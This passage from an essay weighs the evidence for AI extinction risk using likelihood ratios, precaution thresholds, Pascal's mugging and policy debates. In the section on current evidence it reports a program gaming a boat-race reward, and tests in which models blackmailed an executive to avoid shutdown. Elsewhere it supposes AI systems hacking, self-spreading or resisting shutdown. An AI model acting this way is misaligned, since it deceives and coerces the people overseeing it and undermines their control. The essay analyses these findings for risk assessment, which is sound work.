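Someone who starts at 4% needs almost no further evidence to reach Carlsmith's figure, but starting at 0.03% requires evidence that counts as decisive on Jeffreys's scale. Agreeing to the six premises one at a time does not remove that requirement.

But Carlsmith's estimate includes futures in which people survive without power, while the base rates are only for extinction. If people survived half of the catastrophes he has in mind, his figure for extinction would be about 2.5%, and the ratio needed to reach it from 0.03% would fall to about 85. He also leaves out extinction caused by people deliberately misusing AI, which an estimate of extinction from AI in general would include.

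The estimates also have different end dates. If the risk were the same every year, Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 would correspond to about 8% by 2100. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that steady, so the conversion is rough, but it shows that the tournament's 3% by 2100 is further below Carlsmith's estimate than it looks.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
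| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date given | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |

Carlsmith's premises also show how much a particular kind of evidence could change his estimate. If it became certain that people would build highly capable AI agents, the first two premises would rise to 100% and the estimate to about 10%. If it became certain that some of these agents would seek power and do enormous damage, but nothing else changed, the estimate would be about 8%. In practice, one discovery would probably affect several premises. Still, faster progress in AI can't by itself raise his estimate much above 10%, because his remaining doubts are about whether AI will be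 safe and whether people could stop it.

### How strong is the evidence so far?

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), Rose Hadshar, one of Rosenberg's co-authors, found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Hadshar also thought there were strong theoretical reasons to expect power-seeking, but she knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power against its designers' wishes. She called the evidence concerning but inconclusive.

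The weight of a finding like the boat race depends partly on how likely it would be if AI never caused extinction. Badly specified goals cause trouble in schools and companies too, so we should expect some trouble of this kind from AI in either case. Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing such failures by now if AI will eventually cause extinction, and a 50% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises a prior of 0.4% to only 0.7%. Even if the failures were certain given eventual extinction, the ratio would be only 2.

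Since Hadshar's review, researchers have found behaviour closer to what she was looking for. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models in invented workplaces. In one test, a model could read in company emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and several models from other companies did so in about 80% or more.

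These results are striking, but the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. The models had also learned from human writing, which contains many examples of blackmail. Suppose such a test had a 95% chance of giving this result if AI will eventually cause extinction and a 60% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.6.

The ratio would be higher for a sceptic who had not expected AI to behave like this. If they thought a safe AI had only a 10% chance of failing the test, they should now accept a ratio of nearly 10. Raising the 10% to 60% after seeing the result would be unfair unless the details of the test justify it.

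The forecasters in the 2023 study had already considered laboratory results of this general kind. One question was about four peer-reviewed demonstrations, in different domains, of AI models independently adopting subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.10% to 0.15%, a ratio of 1.5. One concerned participant wrote that this was "not very difficult to demonstrate" and wouldn't change much.

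Incidents outside the laboratory could be stronger evidence. Another question was whether developers would disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it had, for example, hacked into computers or tried to spread without anyone telling it to. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance. They would have doubled their odds of catastrophe if this happened, while the concerned group would have raised theirs by about 30%. The sceptics would have raised their odds more after a finding that AI could reliably copy itself and resist being shut down.

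How much a real incident should count depends on why it happened. If an agent breaks into another computer because it is recklessly pursuing an assigned task, the break-in shows that the safeguards failed, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI would hide its plans from people for years. Early incidents can also make later ones less likely if companies and governments respond. In the 2023 study, six concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI more seriously.

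Progress in AI has often been faster than forecasters expected. In the tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. By 8 May a model had reached 3.1 hours.

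This is good evidence that powerful AI may arrive soon, but much weaker evidence that it will kill everyone. The superforecasters' answers from 2022 imply that even the arrival of AGI by 2070 would have a ratio of only about 4.5. Their repeated underestimates are also a reason to trust their other AI forecasts a little less, but don't show how far off their extinction estimate is.

Several weak findings could add up. Five independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 each would have a combined ratio of about 19, enough to raise a prior of 0.4% to 7%. But the boat race, the blackmail and many similar results may all show the same thing, that present training methods don't reliably give AI the goals people want. Once we know this, another example adds little, as with the repeated studies of heart drugs.

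A combined likelihood ratio between 2 and 10 seems defensible for these findings, and would raise a prior of 0.4% to between 0.8% and 3.9%. A ratio of 100 is hard to defend, because it would mean that findings like these would appear in at most 1 in 100 worlds where AI never kills everyone. Rapid progress, badly specified goals and alarming tests would surely be more common than that in worlds where people eventually learn to control AI.

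### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence for an AI catastrophe falls well short of what is needed. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) examines the idea that AI systems will improve themselves so quickly that they soon become far more intelligent than any human. Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim about growth and says its defenders must provide extraordinary evidence.

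Thorstad argues that much of the evidence about growth points the other way. Good ideas tend to become harder to find. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the 2010s sustaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth also runs into bottlenecks. If AI makes every part of research a thousand times faster except experiments that take a month, each round of improvement still takes at least a month.

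He has also criticised the argument that AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Even if power is that useful, it doesn't follow that AI systems will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Like Szilard's reasoning before the discovery of fission, the claim that power is useful could be correct whether or not real AI systems were going to be dangerous, so by itself it has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

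The strongest reply is that a catastrophe doesn't require such rapid self-improvement. Carlsmith's premises require AI that outperforms people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking and persuasion, but AI could reach that level gradually. The sceptics in the 2023 study thought there was a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100. If they are right, the dispute is about what happens afterwards, and slow growth in the past isn't much evidence about that.

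This reply counters anyone who uses doubts about rapid self-improvement to dismiss the whole risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. The superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction at 1% even if AGI arrived by 2070, and raising that to 10% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. The findings so far may not be that strong, and since the 1% already assumes that AGI arrives, the speed of recent progress would add little.

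Thorstad is right that the evidence can't support a high probability of extinction for someone who starts at 0.03%. But that low prior also needs justifying, and his arguments about growth only partly justify it. They suggest that a sudden takeover is less likely, which matters because large animals fared better where humans didn't appear suddenly. Even there, humans seem to have wiped out 11 to 26% of them, which is hundreds of times higher than 0.03%, so a sceptic still has to explain why the arrival of humans is the wrong comparison for AI.

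## Does acting on a risk need as much evidence as believing in it?

Acting on a risk often requires far less evidence than showing that it is probable. People buy smoke alarms without believing that their homes will probably burn down. Thorstad may be right that the evidence doesn't make an AI catastrophe probable, but it could still make one probable enough to act on. The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence doesn't distinguish between these two standards.

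### The threshold for action

Suppose an event would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would prevent the whole loss. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth its cost when

**p > C / L**

If moving a concert indoors costs $1,000 and rain would cost the organiser $10,000, she should move it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. This rule comes from weather forecasting. Carter (1972) credits it to Thompson and Brier (1955) in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*.

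Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.01%, and a precaution is worth taking if that probability rises above 0.1%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 10 would justify the precaution, but it would take a ratio of about 10,000 to make the claim more likely than not.

| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 0.1% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | already above it | about 250 |
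| 0.03% | about 3.3 | about 3,300 |
| 0.01% | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 100,000 | about 100 million |

The lower target cuts the required evidence by a factor of 999 in every row. Even that reduction doesn't help much in the last row, so the prior still matters when the threshold for action is low.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) illustrates the difference with forecasts from Metaculus, the forecasting site where Hickman works. The site's estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. A family in Kyiv that had decided to leave at 30% would have gone in December, while one that waited for 70% would have had only 13 days before the invasion.

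Carter notes that the rule gives the lowest costs over many similar decisions. Someone too poor to survive a run of losses should take precautions more often. Humanity can go extinct only once, so it can't average that loss over many decisions, and the rule's threshold for acting is, if anything, too high.

### What a 1% risk would justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average income.

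In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. Half of this risk would remain however much was spent on safety, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, even with no weight on future generations. The figure falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%. By his formula, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches about 0.25%.

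That threshold falls between the median estimates of the two groups in the 2022 tournament. Spreading the risk evenly up to 2100 gives about 0.05% per decade for the superforecasters and about 0.4% for the AI experts. A superforecaster at the median would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 5 to reach the threshold. But nobody has measured how well safety spending works, and if it were one-fifth as effective as Jones assumes, spending nothing would be best even at a 1% risk.

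The threshold also depends on the precaution. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a risk of around 1% would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. In their main scenario, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year but might escape human correction and, if it did, might kill everyone fifty years later. A planner would still develop it if the chance of escape was below 1.2%. A 1% risk could therefore justify enormous spending on safety but not a halt, because a halt would also give up the growth.

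### "Big Bang, Low Bar"

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks public debate about AI ignores this principle. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as fearmongering and told people to stop.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, had warned that rubber seals called O-rings might fail in the cold. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected.

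The engineers could justify a delay without showing that the shuttle would probably explode. Suppose a delay would have been a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Delaying would then have been justified if the risk of that loss was above 0.1%. NASA's managers cited a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, far below that threshold. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry estimated about 1 in 100, well above the threshold even before allowing for the cold.

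The shuttle's record couldn't settle whether the risk per launch was 1 in 100 or the managers' much lower figure. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Challenger had already made nine successful launches. At a risk of 1 in 100, nine successes in a row have a probability of 91%, and they are only 1.1 times as likely under the managers' figure.

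Price concludes that the burden of proof in the AI debate falls mostly on those who want to dismiss the risk. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights. He is right that calmly dismissing the risk requires much better support than *Nature* gave. But high stakes affect only what we should do about a risk, not how probable it is. For example, doctors can admit every patient with chest pain without believing that all of them are having heart attacks.

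The aviation figure also leaves out the cost of the precaution. In the example from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, a physics experiment with a very careful safety report still had an overall risk of about one in a million, ten times Price's limit, because the report might be wrong. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about particle accelerators, values each life at $5 million and multiplies by the world's population, for a loss of roughly $35 quadrillion. The expected loss is $35 billion if the risk is one in a million, and $35 million if it is one in a billion, as the report estimated. Whether the experiment should go ahead then depends almost entirely on how much people trust the physicists' argument.

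### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, it seems that anyone can justify anything by describing a big enough disaster. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this worry with a story. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. He claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can therefore expect to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet.

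Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger's trick is to name the prize only after Pascal has committed to a probability, so the mugger can always choose a number large enough to make the deal look good. Pascal could protect himself by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises, as he does earlier in the story when the mugger offers money. If he halved the probability every time the prize doubled, a bigger prize would never improve the offer.

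Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, saw why this defence is hard to build into a general theory. Common formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower prior the longer it takes to describe, but a huge number can have a very short description. In one notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers about 7.6 trillion threes high. The prize can therefore grow much faster than the prior shrinks.

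The mugger's words also provide almost no evidence, because a liar who wanted the wallet would say the same thing. Without evidence, it is about as likely that some other magician rewards people who refuse muggers as that the mugger is telling the truth. Pascal should act on the difference that handing over the wallet makes, and these two possibilities roughly cancel, as with the dropped pencil.

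Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, and says any practical reply has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, where "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny".

This answer is incomplete, because the mugger could also claim to be certain, and Pascal still wouldn't have to believe him. When the probability is in dispute, we need to know what probability a listener should assign after hearing the claim. Suppose she would put the risk at 0.01%, but then hears experts put it at 5%. If she thinks the experts' figure has about a 2% chance of being right, her overall estimate is about 0.1%, which is enough to justify the precaution in the first example. For her estimate to be well below that, she has to be more than 98% sure that the experts are wrong.

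Price's argument still needs evidence that the formula can't supply, as Carlsmith's premises did. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% treats the experts' warning as evidence of 10 to 1, which means comparable experts would have to give such warnings at most a tenth as often about technologies that turn out to be harmless as about dangerous ones. This is plausible, since scientists rarely say that their own field might kill everyone. But people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to go into AI research, which makes a false alarm more likely than it would be in other fields.

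Price's answer works for someone with a prior of 0.01% and a threshold for acting of 0.1%. It fails for someone who starts at 1 in 100 million, because no expert warning is likely to raise the odds by the required factor of 100,000. One difference between the threat of extinction and the mugging is that the number of people alive is fixed before anyone estimates the probability. But if the loss includes everyone who might ever live, the stakes are no longer fixed, because somebody can always imagine a larger future.

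### Reasons that others can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor think this style of reasoning is dangerous in government. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, and they have argued that the 1% estimate has no sound basis. They don't mind companies or individuals using such forecasts. But they think a government that limits people's freedom has to give reasons the public can examine, and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, it has to explain to everyone who would have benefited why they should give that up.

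Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on whoever proposes restrictions, while Price does the opposite. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price likens AI to the emergency room, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat a restriction on AI more like a conviction. The comparison with a court fits a ban better than a requirement to report accidents, which takes little away from anyone.

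Narayanan and Kapoor are right to demand public reasons, but the demand should also apply to doing nothing. If the risk is real, a decision not to act exposes people to it without their consent, and they can reasonably ask for an explanation too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also be good if the risk turns out to be high.

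### Can a track record expose exaggeration?

A government might try to avoid the argument by trusting forecasters with good records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to distinguish F, who always gives the true probability, from G, who does the same except that he says 1% when the true probability is lower. The estimate assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events and that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so G's habit affects only one forecast in a hundred.

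The logarithmic score rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On the affected events, F's average advantage is of the order of 0.01, so over all events it is of the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck matters far more, because the scores have a variance of about 0.1. For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the number of forecasts must be of the order of

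1 / 0.01^4 = 100 million

With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it is of the order of 1/0.01^6, or a trillion.

These figures depend heavily on the set-up. If both people forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. Looking only at the rare events takes even fewer forecasts. Suppose someone keeps saying 1% when the truth is one in a million. If 1% were right, about 3 of 300 such events would happen, and there would be a 5% chance that none did. So 300 independent forecasts can be enough to detect an exaggeration as large as the one that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, but if the person said 1 in 10,000 instead, it would take about 30,000.

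But nobody can collect 300 forecasts of human extinction, and a forecaster who is accurate about rare storms or bankruptcies may still exaggerate the danger from AI. Their point that AI extinction has no good reference class supports their case more than the calculation does.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. And if she thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right, her best answer is their mean, about 0.5%. But although 0.5% shouldn't be read as a precise measurement, it is still the right figure to compare with C/L, because the expected loss also depends on the mean.

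### When the precaution is risky too

Precautions can fail, and some create dangers of their own. Suppose a precaution removes a fraction r of the risk p but adds a new risk q of the same disaster. It is then worth taking when

**(r × p − q) × L > C**

As L grows, the cost C matters less, so high stakes can justify an expensive precaution. But the precaution must still remove more risk than it adds (r × p > q). If the risk is 1% and a restriction would remove a tenth of it, the restriction does more harm than good whenever it adds a risk of more than 0.1%, even if it is free.

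When Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably backfire, they are in effect claiming that q is larger than r × p. That could be true if, for example, restrictions in one country moved the work to less careful companies elsewhere. But Hickman asks how much they think the risk would rise. If estimates of p are too unreliable to support a restriction, the same objection applies to using estimates of q to rule one out.

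False alarms can also do harm by making people less likely to obey later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled this effect for weather warnings in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* and found that it can be better to issue warnings only at a probability above C/L. Someone who sounds the alarm about AI at a probability of 0.1% will nearly always be wrong, and may be ignored when the evidence gets stronger.

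Casper and colleagues offer a way to act on weak evidence without restricting what anyone builds. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require companies to register their largest systems, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by asking for more proof.

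The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because researchers could count deaths among smokers, and nobody can do that for extinction. Process rules answer much of the objection about public reasons, since a government can defend incident reporting by pointing to ordinary accidents and fraud. But a register of AI systems reduces risk only if someone reads it and is prepared to act on what it shows, and by then the government may have to decide on a restriction after all.
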